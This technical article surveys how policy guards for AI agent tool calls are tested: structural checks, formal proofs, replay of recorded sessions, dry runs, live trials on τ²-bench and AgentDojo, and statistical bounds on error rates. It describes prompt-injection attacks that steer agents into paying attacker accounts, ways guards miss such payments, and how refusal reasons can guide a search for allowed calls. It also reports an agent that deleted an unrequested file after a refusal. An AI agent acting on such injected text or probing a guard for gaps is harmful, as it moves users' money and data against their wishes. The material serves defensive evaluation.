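NOMOS checks for this kind of deadlock one rule at a time, so it can miss one that two rules create together. Yu and colleagues wrote a file with two rules, each blocking the tool that the other needs, and it loaded without an error. Two of AWS's Dogwood examples would also deadlock if a team used them as its only rules. One permits a transfer only after a successful balance lookup, and the other permits a balance lookup only after a successful transfer, so neither tool could ever run. Permitting the lookup unconditionally would end the deadlock but make the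 second rule pointless.

A tester can find such deadlocks by first listing the tools that the agent can call immediately. The tester then adds every tool whose requirements the listed tools can satisfy, and repeats this step until the list stops growing. Any tool still missing can never run. The result depends on correctly identifying which tools satisfy which conditions.

None of these checks examines what a rule means. The rule that blocked basic economy customers from changing cabin passed them all, because it named a real tool, a real argument and a condition that the guard could evaluate. The researchers also replay the rules over recorded sessions to look for such errors.

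### Proving code, and reasoning over events

Yu and colleagues compare NOMOS with two systems that use heavier methods. In VeriGuard, a model writes each policy as Python code, and a program verifier checks the code against a contract, which states what must be true before and after the code runs. For the refund policy, the contract could require that if the amount is a number and the code returns "allow", the amount is below 200. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the system revises the code until the proof succeeds.

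This guarantee is stronger than anything the NOMOS checks provide, because it covers what the code does for every input that meets the contract's starting conditions. But every policy needs a formal contract, and the team has to maintain the verification software. VeriGuard also calls a language model at each check to convert the agent's data into the code's arguments, and the proof does not cover that conversion. If the agent proposes a refund of $250 and the model passes 25 to the code, the code correctly allows 25 and the guard makes a false allow.

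FORGE is designed for rules about history. It records how events in a session depend on one another and applies rules in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from recorded ones. A Datalog rule for indirect dependence looks like this:

```
depends(X, Z) :- depends(X, Y), depends(Y, Z).
```

Under a transitive dependency rule, X depends on Z if X depends on some Y that depends on Z. With such a rule, a policy can forbid an email whose text comes from a confidential file, even if the agent summarised the file and translated the summary first. A rule that checks only the email's arguments has no record of where the text came from.

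Unlike Cedar's toolkit, FORGE can analyse rules about history. Its checks find rules that contradict or duplicate each other, rules that another rule already covers, and conditions under which a result is reachable. But a model translates the written policy into Datalog, so the translation must be checked separately, through manual review and tests of whether the rules cover and follow from the original clauses. With FORGE, agents passed 88 of 90 trials on six selected customer-service tasks, compared with 52 without it. Yu and colleagues point out that FORGE's developers do not report how often its checks find defects, so it is hard to tell how much the checks contribute.

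| System | What its checks can establish | What it needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Analysis | A property or comparison holds for every single request | A schema, and a property or second policy | Does not cover temporal conditions |
| NOMOS | Each rule is free of the listed structural defects | A vocabulary of conditions and two lists | Can miss deadlocks between rules |
| VeriGuard | Policy code satisfies its contract | A contract for each policy and a program verifier | A model still supplies the code's arguments |
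| FORGE | Whether rules over history conflict or overlap | A record of how events depend on each other | The translation needs manual review |

For teams that already use Cedar, its analysis gives the most certainty about limits on single calls for the least work. The NOMOS checks are practical to run whenever a rule file changes, and they catch faults that the other methods may not cover. A contract for each policy is harder to justify unless a mistake would have very serious consequences.

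### What a proof assumes

A proof assumes that somebody stated the right properties. It covers only the ones on the list, and Fisler and colleagues warn that such lists are rarely complete. In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts rules for agents and checks them by automated reasoning. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes the company's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that the logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation". That claim is too strong because, as Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) explains, a language model drafts the policies from company documents and can misread a document before any proof begins.

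Greenlight can help people notice such errors because it flags conflicting rules and shows which scenarios and recorded calls a change would block. That preview helps teams find false blocks, but to find false allows, they also need to see what the change would newly permit.

**The model of a request must match real requests.** Margrave's first analysis of the university policy found that a student could assign grades, although no rule permitted it. XACML lets one request contain several actions, so the student could ask both to receive a grade, which the policy permits, and to assign one. The researchers removed this counterexample by limiting each request to one action. They removed another by assuming that no professor is also a student.

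Both assumptions shrink the set of requests that the analysis considers without changing the policy. If the real system accepts a request with two actions, the proof does not cover that request. Fisler and colleagues therefore say that someone must check the surrounding software against these assumptions and managers have to decide which roles may overlap. Similarly, for an agent's tools, a proof that amounts stay below 200 shows that refunds stay below $200 only if the refund tool reads the number as dollars.

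AWS's proofs are about its mathematical model of Cedar, so they apply to the working engine only if it behaves like the model. Only tests check this, and according to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Cedar, developers run them on randomly generated inputs. The tests are good evidence that the engine matches the model, but applying a proof about every request to the engine still depends on samples.

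The rest of the guard may have had less scrutiny than Cedar's core. Strands Box, an AWS sandbox, sends an agent's commands, code and network traffic through several interpreters and interceptors, which query a Dogwood engine for a decision. In Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), AWS engineer Marc Brooker acknowledges that this design requires users to trust more code and that "bugs could mean bypassed policy".

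## What do recorded sessions and live agent runs add?

Agents make calls that no tester thought to put in a test suite.使用 recorded sessions and live runs, a team can check how a policy treats such calls before relying on it. Replay runs the policy over calls from recorded sessions. In a dry run, the guard judges calls as the agent makes them but blocks none. In a live trial, the guard enforces its decisions, and the agent has to deal with the refusals.

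### Replaying sessions that went well

NOMOS, which turns written policies into rules, replays its new rules over sessions that were recorded without a guard and in which the agent completed its task. For each tool a rule covers, it counts the calls the rule would have refused. A good prohibition should seldom interfere with successful work, so a rule that would refuse nearly every call to a tool is probably wrong.

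Yu and colleagues developed the check on a simulated telecom company. The company's policy tells its support agent to make sure that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model that drafted the rules got this backwards and wrote a rule that blocks tools while the customer has an overdue bill. The rule covered two tools:

| Tool | Purpose | Calls in successful sessions | Calls the rule would refuse |
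|---|---|---|---|
| `send_payment_request` | Ask the customer to pay a bill | 49 | 47 (95.9%) |
| `resume_line` | Restore a suspended phone line | 44 | 0 |

The rule makes no sense for payment requests, because an overdue bill is the only proper reason to send one. Yet it had passed all of NOMOS's structural checks. About half of the successful sessions (49 of 96) included a payment request, so the rule would have disrupted a large part of the agent's ordinary work.

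The same condition makes sense for suspended lines, since the customer should pay before the company restores the service. The fault is therefore in applying the rule to `send_payment_request`, and the right repair is to take that tool off the rule's list. Deleting the whole rule or reversing its condition would lose a useful protection. Counting refusals for the rule as a whole would have made the fault harder to see, because 47 refusals out of 93 calls is only about 51%.

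NOMOS flags a pairing when it would refuse at least 90% of the calls. The threshold is 90% instead of 100% because the faulty pairing let two payment requests through, so it is based on a single known fault. No pairing in the airline or retail rules reached it, not even the one that wrongly stops basic economy customers from changing cabin. In successful sessions, all the rules together would have refused 31 of the 43 calls (72%) to the tool that changes cabins and flights. The refusal rate helps find the worst faults quickly, but somebody should also read a sample of the refusals from pairings below the threshold.

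A successful session can still contain improper calls, so a refusal in one may be correct. In the retail recordings, 52 of the 239 successful sessions contained a violation under the stricter reading of the disputed confirmation clause. Replay also provides no evidence about tools that the recordings never use. In the airline sessions, the agent never successfully completed a task that involved sending a travel certificate, so NOMOS reports the confirmation rule for that tool as unobserved.

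To find false allows by replay, the tester has to know which recorded calls the guard should have refused. Yu and colleagues used their separate, hand-written rules to identify those calls. The compiled rules refused 228 of the 234 airline calls that the hand-written rules refused, but only 153 of the 190 retail calls. Most of the 43 missed calls point to requirements that the compiler had left out or had not applied to every relevant tool.

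Some guard software includes a replay function. ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* describes `simulate()`, which takes a list of recorded calls and a policy. It returns the decision on each call, the totals, and a list of the calls the policy would deny or send for approval. Each recorded call has a tool name and arguments, and can also have user attributes, so a tester can replay the same call as an ordinary user and then as an administrator.

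The documentation also shows how to compare two policies on the same recording by subtracting one policy's total denials from the other's, which can mislead. If the old policy denies only a harmless search and the new one denies only a dangerous deletion, the difference is zero, and the sample code labels the new policy "more permissive". Comparing the decisions call by call is safer. The simulation also leaves out the guard's approval handlers, rate limits, injection detectors and output filters, so a call that passes in simulation could still fail in use.

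### What a recording cannot do after a refusal

A live agent adapts when it is refused. It may ask the customer a question, try other arguments or give up. A recording continues with the steps the agent took when nothing was refused.

If a customer says "yes" once and the agent then makes two bookings, NOMOS refuses the second in replay because it requires a fresh confirmation for each. A live agent could ask again and then complete the booking. Refusals of this kind explain why, in replay, NOMOS would have stopped five of the six bookings in successful airline sessions. In live runs, the agent completed more airline tasks with the guard on than without it.

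An agent can also respond badly to a refusal. In one live session, a customer confirmed a booking, the agent's first attempt to make it failed because of a data-format error, and the agent tried again. NOMOS refused the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it apologised for a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human. Replaying a recorded session cannot show whether a refusal would lead to one extra question or end the task.

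### Logging decisions without enforcing them

A dry run uses current traffic, so it covers tools and tasks that are too new to appear in old recordings. Google offers one for its semantic governance policies, a preview feature that uses a language model to judge tool calls. Administrators write the rules in plain English. Google Cloud's *Overview* explains that the model reads these rules along with the user's request, the conversation, the list of tools and the proposed call, which must both match the request and comply with the rules. In one example, a customer asks for a refund on an $89 order, but a rule disallows automatic refunds above $75. The guard denies the call because it breaks the rule, even though the customer did ask for the refund.

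According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the guard evaluates and logs every call in dry run mode but blocks none. Each log entry includes a verdict and the model's reason for it. Administrators can look for verdicts they disagree with, reword the rules and try again. Because the guard also checks calls against the user's request, it may deny a call that breaks no rule. Administrators can turn that check off to test their own rules alone.

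Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* quotes Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, who warns that the verdicts come from a language model and "may vary", and recommends a dry run before enforcement. The most important tool calls therefore need repeated trials, since one correct verdict in the log is not enough.

Sehrawat also advises putting any fact that a rule depends on into the agent's instructions. One sample rule restricts who may receive quarterly results before the earnings release. If nobody has given the agent the release date, the judge can't reliably determine whether the restriction still applies. A dry run can expose this gap if someone reads the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts.

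The drawback of a dry run is that forbidden calls still run. If the guard would deny deleting a folder, the log records the denial, but the agent deletes the folder. A team with no other protection should therefore use test accounts and copies of its data.

AWS's AgentCore lets a team test one new policy while the others stay in force. *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how the engine evaluates the new policy on every request and counts how often it would have changed the decision. If a new prohibition matches 300 requests, the count is zero when existing rules already deny them all and 300 when the guard now allows them all, in which case somebody should check whether those requests were legitimate. A count of zero can also mean that the policy never matched anything, so the engine reports matches separately.

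AgentCore evaluates each trial policy with the active policies but without the other trial policies. Suppose the active policy permits refunds under $1,000, and a team tries out a permission for refunds up to $2,000 and a prohibition on refunds above $1,500. For a refund of $1,800, the engine reports that the permission would change the decision and the prohibition would not. If the team then activates both, the refund stays blocked because of the prohibition. A team that plans to activate policies together therefore needs to test them together, for example by replay.

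Trial mode can also help set a threshold. Some AgentCore rules block a call when a model's score for harmful content passes a threshold. AWS suggests starting at a value such as 0.7, collecting scores from days or weeks of traffic, and having people label a sample that includes high, middling and low scores. The labels show how many harmless requests each threshold would block and how many harmful ones it would miss.

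ai-tool-guard's dry run avoids harm in a different way. The tools do not run at all, and the agent receives a placeholder with the tool's name and arguments. The folder survives, but an agent that asks for a customer's order and gets a placeholder has nothing to work with, so the rest of the session may look little like real use. In all these designs, the agent never has to respond to a refusal. For that, the guard has to enforce its decisions.

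### A live trial with simulated customers

In τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark behind the airline and retail examples, a language model plays the customer. The benchmark mainly scores whether the company's database ends in the correct state. It also measures reliability over repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the chance that *k* attempts picked at random were all successes is:

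pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 80% on pass^1 but 40% on pass^3, because four of the ten possible sets of three attempts contain no failure. The benchmark averages these scores over all tasks.

τ²-bench doesn't count policy violations as such, so Yu and colleagues counted them with their hand-written rules. They used gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model, as both agent and customer. The agent made five attempts at each of 50 airline tasks and four at each of 114 retail tasks:

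| Domain | Guard | Calls to tools that change data | Violations | Violation rate (95% interval) | Tasks completed (pass^1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | None | 353 | 234 | 66.3% (61.2–71.0) | 39.2% |
| Airline | NOMOS | 116 | 3 | 2.6% (0.9–7.3) | 47.6% |
| Retail | None | 611 | 188 | 30.8% (27.2–34.5) | 52.4% |
| Retail | NOMOS | 582 | 40 | 6.9% (5.1–9.2) | 50.2% |

The intervals treat every call as independent, but repeated attempts at one task tend to produce similar calls, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Under the more lenient reading of the confirmation clause, violation rates were also lower with the guard, at 2.6% for the airline and 5.3% for the retailer.

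The violation rate covers only calls that ran, so a guard could lower it by blocking nearly every call. The number of calls hardly changed in retail, but it fell by two thirds for the airline, so the table's last column matters more there. Airline task completion rose by 8.4 percentage points, although the 95% interval, from −1.2 to +18.0, includes no change. The gain in reliability was clearer, with pass^3 rising from 23.0% to 37.0% and an interval for the gain of 2.6 to 25.4 points. In retail, completion fell by 2.2 points, which could easily be chance.

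A rise in completion is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent should refuse some airline tasks. When the researchers repeated the airline trial with another model, Llama-3.3-70B, completion rose from 22.8% to 46.8% with the guard on, while calls that could change data fell from 413 to 28. About 117 of the 250 sessions with the guard on succeeded, so at least 89 of the successes involved no change to the database. A guard that blocks too much can do well on tasks that require no change. An airline would want to know how the guard performs on tasks that require one, which Kang and colleagues measured separately for other guards.

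A combined measure counts only tasks that the agent completes without a violation. On this measure, the airline score with gemma rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, and the retail score from 41.0% to 47.8%. The retail gain almost disappeared under the lenient reading of the confirmation clause.

The remaining violations also showed where the guard fell short. All three in the airline trial concerned baggage charges. In retail, 21 of the 40 involved two requirements that NOMOS had never turned into rules, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. The researchers' hand-written rules had also missed both until an audit found them. Adding the two requirements to the answer key raised the measured retail violation rate with the guard from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the guard had not changed.

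### A live trial with attacks

AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection in simulated environments for banking, travel, office work and Slack. Each test pairs a user's ordinary task with an attacker's goal, and puts the attacker's text where the agent will read it. The benchmark scores whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker reached the goal, mostly by inspecting the final state of the environment. It also runs the ordinary tasks without attacks.

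Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with Progent, the guard by Shi and colleagues, on the banking tasks. Both check calls against fixed rules, but the rules come from different places. Progent has a language model write a policy for each task from the user's request, and then update it as the agent learns more. NOMOS compiles one policy document in advance and applies the same rules to every task. The agent was again gemma-4-26B-A4B, which also wrote Progent's policies:

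| Result | No guard | Progent | NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, out of 288 | 134 (46.5%) | 16 (5.6%) | 0 (0.0%) |
| User's task completed during an attack | 64.9% | 52.1% | 67.4% |
| Normal tasks completed, out of 48 runs | 38 (79.2%) | 30 (62.5%) | 34 (70.8%) |

The 288 attacked runs are two repetitions of 16 tasks with nine attacker goals each, and the 48 normal runs are three repetitions of the same 16 tasks. With so few tasks, the figures for normal work are imprecise. Progent's loss of 16.7 points has a 95% interval of 4.2 to 31.2. NOMOS's loss of 8.3 points has an interval that runs from a loss of 20.8 to a gain of 2.1. The gap between the two guards on normal tasks could also be due to chance. During attacks, NOMOS's advantage over Progent in completing the user's task was larger, at 15.3 points, and statistically clearer.

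An attack can fail because the guard stopped it or because the agent ignored it. With NOMOS on, the agent attempted the attacker's call in 122 of the 288 runs, and the guard refused it every time. These refusals contributed to the count of zero successful attacks, although zero in 288 runs does not prove that the true rate is zero. The count also leaves out eight runs in which the agent sent the payment requested by the attacker to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allows.

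Two tasks accounted for 12 of the 16 successful attacks against Progent. In the first, the user asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month", and in the second, to pay a bill stored in a file. Neither request names the recipient's account, so a policy derived from the request could not specify the recipient, and the attacker's account number passed. NOMOS allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before, so it refused the attacker's account in both tasks. It also refused the legitimate payment in the second task, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

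The comparison favors NOMOS in some ways. Its developers ran the comparison and wrote the banking policy themselves because AgentDojo does not supply one. They also revised that policy after seeing it obstruct normal tasks in the same benchmark, though they did not examine the attacked runs. They could test Progent only with automatically written policies because its public code includes no hand-written ones. Shi and colleagues report that attack success across AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0% with Progent's automatically written policies, and to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion.

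### Why false blocks belong beside false allows

Like a suite made up only of forbidden calls, a score for attacks alone would favour a guard that refuses everything. The results of NOMOS in the four AgentDojo environments, with gemma as the agent, illustrate the problem:

| Environment | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, NOMOS | Normal tasks completed, no guard | Normal tasks completed, NOMOS |
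|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The guard had its best result against attacks in Slack, but the agent completed only three of 21 normal tasks with it, compared with 19 without it. Slack users routinely ask for things like a summary of an article that a colleague posted. The agent has to find the link in a message, but the guard permits only links that the user named. An attacker's link also arrives in a message, so the guard blocks both.

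A different set of Slack rules blocked less. One of its rules checked an argument that most of the tools it covered did not have, so the rule never took effect for those tools. The agent completed 12 of the 21 normal tasks, but 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. After NOMOS repaired the rule, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed three tasks. A team needs both the task and attack results to choose between the two sets, and may well decide that neither set is acceptable.

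Task completion is only a rough measure of false blocks. In the normal banking runs, NOMOS refused three calls. Two were legitimate calls to pay the bill in the file. The third was a refund that the agent was about to send to the wrong account, so refusing it was reasonable. The rest of the 8.3-point loss came from runs in which the guard refused nothing and the agent happened to fail. A guard can also wrongly refuse a call without lowering task completion, if the agent finds another way to finish. A report on a live trial should therefore count wrong refusals as well as failed tasks.

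### What the scores depend on

The agent model affects how many attacks would succeed without a guard. In the travel environment, unguarded attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time against gemma and 60.7% against Llama-3.3-70B. Shi and colleagues found that only 6.8% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without a guard, and that Progent lowered this to 0.5%. A low attack success rate with a guard may therefore be due more to the model than to the rules. In the banking trial, NOMOS lowered normal task completion by only 2.1 points for Llama, compared with 8.3 for gemma. But Llama completed just 37.5% of the tasks without a guard, and a guard cannot lower completion on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway.

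When a model writes the policy, the choice of model also affects attack success. Shi and colleagues kept the agent the same and had several models write the policy. Attack success stayed below 5% with all of them, but only the best model brought it down to 1%.

An agent's tools determine which rules are possible. A bank transfer has a field for the recipient, which a rule can compare with the customer's past payments. One of AgentDojo's travel attacks only tries to make the agent recommend a hotel in its reply, so a guard that checks tool calls cannot stop it. This attack accounts for four of the five successful travel attacks against NOMOS with gemma. In the fifth, the agent created a calendar event that the attacker wanted. The written policy allowed the event only if the user had asked for it, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, and this user's request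 for an email satisfied it.

Scoring rules can also distort the result. With Llama as the agent, AgentDojo counted 10.5% of Slack attacks against NOMOS as successful. All 11 had the same goal, which the benchmark scores by the calls the agent attempts instead of the final state. NOMOS had refused all of those calls. Checking such a figure against the guard's log can reveal this kind of error.

A live trial covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Yu and colleagues wrote a second banking attack, which falsely claims that the customer approved the payment and has paid the recipient before. NOMOS stopped this one too, because it takes such facts from the customer's own messages and the bank's records. But the same people designed the guard and the attack, and without a guard the attack succeeded 34.7% of the time, less often than the standard one. AgentDojo's attackers can change only the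 free text in existing records, so the trial did not test an attacker who can influence the transaction history itself, which NOMOS relies on to determine whom the customer has paid before.

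## What does an unbroken run of passes say about the next action?

A guard can pass 300 tests in a row and still be wrong about one call in 200. A long run of passes makes a high error rate unlikely, and a short calculation shows how high it could still be. But the calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the calls the guard will face, which is rarely true of test suites.

### From a clean run to an upper bound

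Suppose a guard decides a fraction *p* of calls wrongly, and a tester draws *n* calls at random. Each call passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the guard were wrong 2% of the time, a run of 300 passes would happen about once in 430 attempts, so such a run is strong evidence against an error rate that high. If the error rate were 0.1%, the same run would happen 74% of the time, so it is only weak evidence against that rate.

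Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the short form to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication, as long as they have counted more than 30 patients.

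| Passes in a row | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong decisions a day at that rate, with a million calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The table gives the worst rate that the run leaves plausible.

The first row matters for guards that stop asking a person once an action has a good record. Taneja and Weber (2026) report in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that a common rule is to stop after ten clean approvals. They calculate that this is between a third and a fifteenth of the evidence that an operator's stated risk tolerance would require. Those approvals may also be weak evidence, since people approve most prompts.

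### The next call and the next million

A bound on the rate doesn't directly give the chance that the next call goes wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that chance with Bayes' rule, which updates an earlier belief in the light of new evidence. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing has this chance of running for a further time *t*:

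*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. If we count calls instead of hours, a guard with 300 passes has about a 99.7% chance of deciding the next call correctly, a 50% chance of deciding the next 300 correctly, and about a 0.03% chance of deciding the next million correctly.

A team may have good reason to start with more confidence, for example because it has proved that the policy never allows a refund above the limit. But passing tests add little to confidence that is already very high. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

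If a test fails and the team repairs the policy, the count of passes should restart from zero. The earlier passes came from testing a different policy, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can do unlimited damage to reliability. The team should also draw new test calls, because it wrote the repair to pass the call that failed.

### What 288 banking runs support

No attack succeeded in NOMOS's 288 AgentDojo banking runs, so the formula gives an upper bound of 1.0%. This bound assumes the runs are independent, but they reuse the same 16 tasks and nine attacker goals, with each combination appearing twice.

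The nine goals also reduce to three kinds of condition, as Yu and colleagues point out. Seven goals depend on whether the customer knows the recipient, one on who supplied a new password, and one on whether the customer asked for a change. The guard checks these conditions the same way however the attacker words the request, so many of the runs repeat a test the guard has already passed.

The bound depends heavily on what counts as a separate trial:

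| Unit counted as one trial | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 288 | 1.0% |
| Every pairing of a task with a goal | 144 | 2.1% |
| Every run in which the agent attempted the attacker's call | 122 | 2.4% |
| Every attacker goal | 9 | 28% |
| Every kind of condition | 3 | 63% |

The last two rows are too pessimistic because they assume that all runs with the same goal or condition must turn out alike. The agent can take different paths and reach the guard with different facts on record. Even with the model set to pick its most likely next word each time, the agent completed the user's task in 64.6% of the attacked runs in one repetition and 70.1% in the other.

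Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a standard correction for related trials. If the trials come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then *n* trials are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. The banking trial has 32 runs for each goal. With an assumed *ρ* of 0.1, its 288 runs are worth about 70, which raises the bound to roughly 4%. With a *ρ* of 1 they are worth nine. Kaur calls this correction an approximation, and a trial without failures gives no way to estimate *ρ*, since every result is the same.

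Adding more runs of the same kind can make the evidence look better than it is. Yu and colleagues report no successful attacks in 572 runs across all their banking trials, including one with a second agent model and one with a different attack text. The formula then gives 0.5%, about half the earlier bound, although the guard still faced the same three kinds of condition.

The upper bound also depends on what counts as a failure. It rises to about 5% if a bank includes the eight injected payments that went to people the customer had paid before.

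### Drawing the calls that will really come

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a failure rate belongs to a program in a particular environment. Tests can predict the rate in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in use. Kaur makes the same point with an extreme case, in which all the faults lie in a region that the tests almost never reach but real use almost always does. A clean test result then places no limit on the failure rate in use.

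Something similar could easily happen at the shop whose new rule mistakenly set no limit on refunds for platinum customers. Its tester could run 300 refunds for ordinary customers, see them all pass and calculate a bound of 1%, but that bound would apply only to ordinary customers.

Hand-picked cases aren't a random sample either, but they are often better at finding faults. Suppose one refund in 200 is for exactly $500, and the policy gets only that amount wrong. A tester who tries the $500 limit finds the fault with one call, while a random sample of 300 refunds would miss it 22% of the time. But a hand-picked suite can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody knows how often calls like those in it will occur.

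To estimate a rate, a team needs calls drawn at random from real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests taking test inputs from past usage or a small trial release, in the hope that future inputs will resemble them. For an agent guard, drawing whole sessions is safer than drawing single calls, since calls within a session tend to be related. The sample goes out of date when developers add a tool or the agent takes on a new kind of work.

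Published test sets may be a poor substitute. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how close the collections are to real attacks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical bounds for agents on multi-step tasks rest on assumptions that audits do not test.

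### Running the same call again

Running the same call 300 times through a guard with fixed rules counts as one trial, because the decision stays the same. Taneja and Weber checked this for their own guard, which sorts commands by their likely consequences. They ran 200 commands against two records with different histories, and the guard classified every command the same way both times.

Repeating a test does add information when the judge is a model. If the judge wrongly allows a call 20% of the time, a single test will miss the problem 80% of the time, but ten tests will all miss it only 11% of the time.

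How much a judge varies depends on the model and the case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models that grade written answers, a task related to judging tool calls. Over five passes, one model changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of the items in one test set, and it rated all of those items close to even. Another model judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71. Repeated tests are therefore most useful for borderline calls.

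Judging one call repeatedly, however, gives no information about other calls. A team that can run 300 judgements and wants to estimate the overall error rate should judge 300 different calls drawn at random. Judging 30 calls ten times each shows which of the 30 get inconsistent judgements but covers far less of what the agent will do.

Judging the same recording again also can't replace running the agent again. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model graded a fixed set of answers five times and gave 98.67% of them the same grade every time. The results varied much more when the tested models produced new answers. One model gave unsafe answers 3 percentage points more often than the baseline model in one run and 5.5 points less often in another, although neither model had changed.

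### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the reliability a team wants to show. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

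An agent guard is much quicker to test than an aircraft's control system. NOMOS takes about three microseconds per decision, so in two and a half hours it could process the three billion calls needed for a bound of one in a billion. The main obstacle is labelling the calls. Butler and Finelli note that testers must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. A person who spent one minute on each call would need about 5,700 years without a break to label all three billion. Even the 30,000 calls needed for a bound of one in 10,000 would take 500 hours.

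A program could label the calls faster, but no number of tests would reveal the mistakes that it shares with the guard.

Safety engineers have long accepted this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing but says that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on it being that reliable. They cite guidelines for British nuclear plants, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. For an agent that makes payments, a daily limit set by the bank would cap the loss from a false allow, whatever the guard's error rate.

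### Random use and deliberate search

So far the calls have arrived at random. If the guard wrongly allows a fraction *p* of all possible calls, then *m* random tries include at least one such call with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

With *p* = 0.001, the chance is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. This model is reasonable for many unrelated users making ordinary requests, but poor for an agent that keeps trying for one particular result after a refusal, because each refusal can help it choose what to try next.

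Suppose a call has ten settings, each either on or off, and the rules allow only one of the 1,024 combinations, which the intended policy forbids. Random guessing would take 1,024 attempts on average to find it. If every refusal identifies a wrong setting, a search that corrects one setting at a time will succeed within eleven attempts. Eleven random attempts would succeed about 1% of the time. The fraction of wrongly allowed calls is the same in both cases, so it is not enough on its own to predict how long a search will take.

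Real refusals rarely give this much information, though guards such as Progent do give a reason. Without reasons, the search in the example would have to rule out combinations one at a time, taking about 512 attempts on average.

A refusal can lead even a non-hostile agent to a false allow. In one of Yu and colleagues' office-work runs, a user asked the agent to delete file 11, and NOMOS refused. The agent then deleted file 1, which neither the user nor the attacker had asked for. NOMOS allowed the call because the number 1 appeared in the user's request, where it only numbered an item in a list. A random sample of ordinary calls might have missed this one because the agent made it only after the refusal.

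Testers can run their own searches, but Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has run only one trial. A second trial requires a different person or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

A search that finds no fault is good evidence that none exists only if it would probably have found one. To measure this, Kaur recommends trying the same procedure on a reference known to have the weakness. For a guard, this could be a copy of the policy with a planted fault. If nine out of ten searches find the planted fault, finding nothing in the real policy cuts the odds of a similar fault by a factor of ten. Random testing would need about 2,300 clean calls to do the same for a fault that affects one call in 1,000, and about 2.3 million for a fault that affects one in a million. The search result applies only to faults that are about as easy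 to find as the planted one.

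## Does every action reach the guard in the form that was tested?

A policy test starts from a request the tester prepared, so it checks only the decision. In a running system, other software has to catch the tool call, turn it into a request, pass it to the policy engine and act on the decision. A fault in any of these steps can let a forbidden call run while every policy test still passes.

Suppose a guard must refuse refunds of $1,000 or more. The tester submits a $2,000 refund, and the engine denies it. In use, the same refund could still go through:

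| Step that the test skips | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Interception | The agent has a second refund tool, and calls to it never reach the guard |
| Translation | The live request puts the amount in a field that the rule does not read |
| Enforcement | The guard records a denial, but the refund runs anyway |
| Failure handling | The guard crashes, and the agent software lets the call proceed |

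### Two controls over the same files

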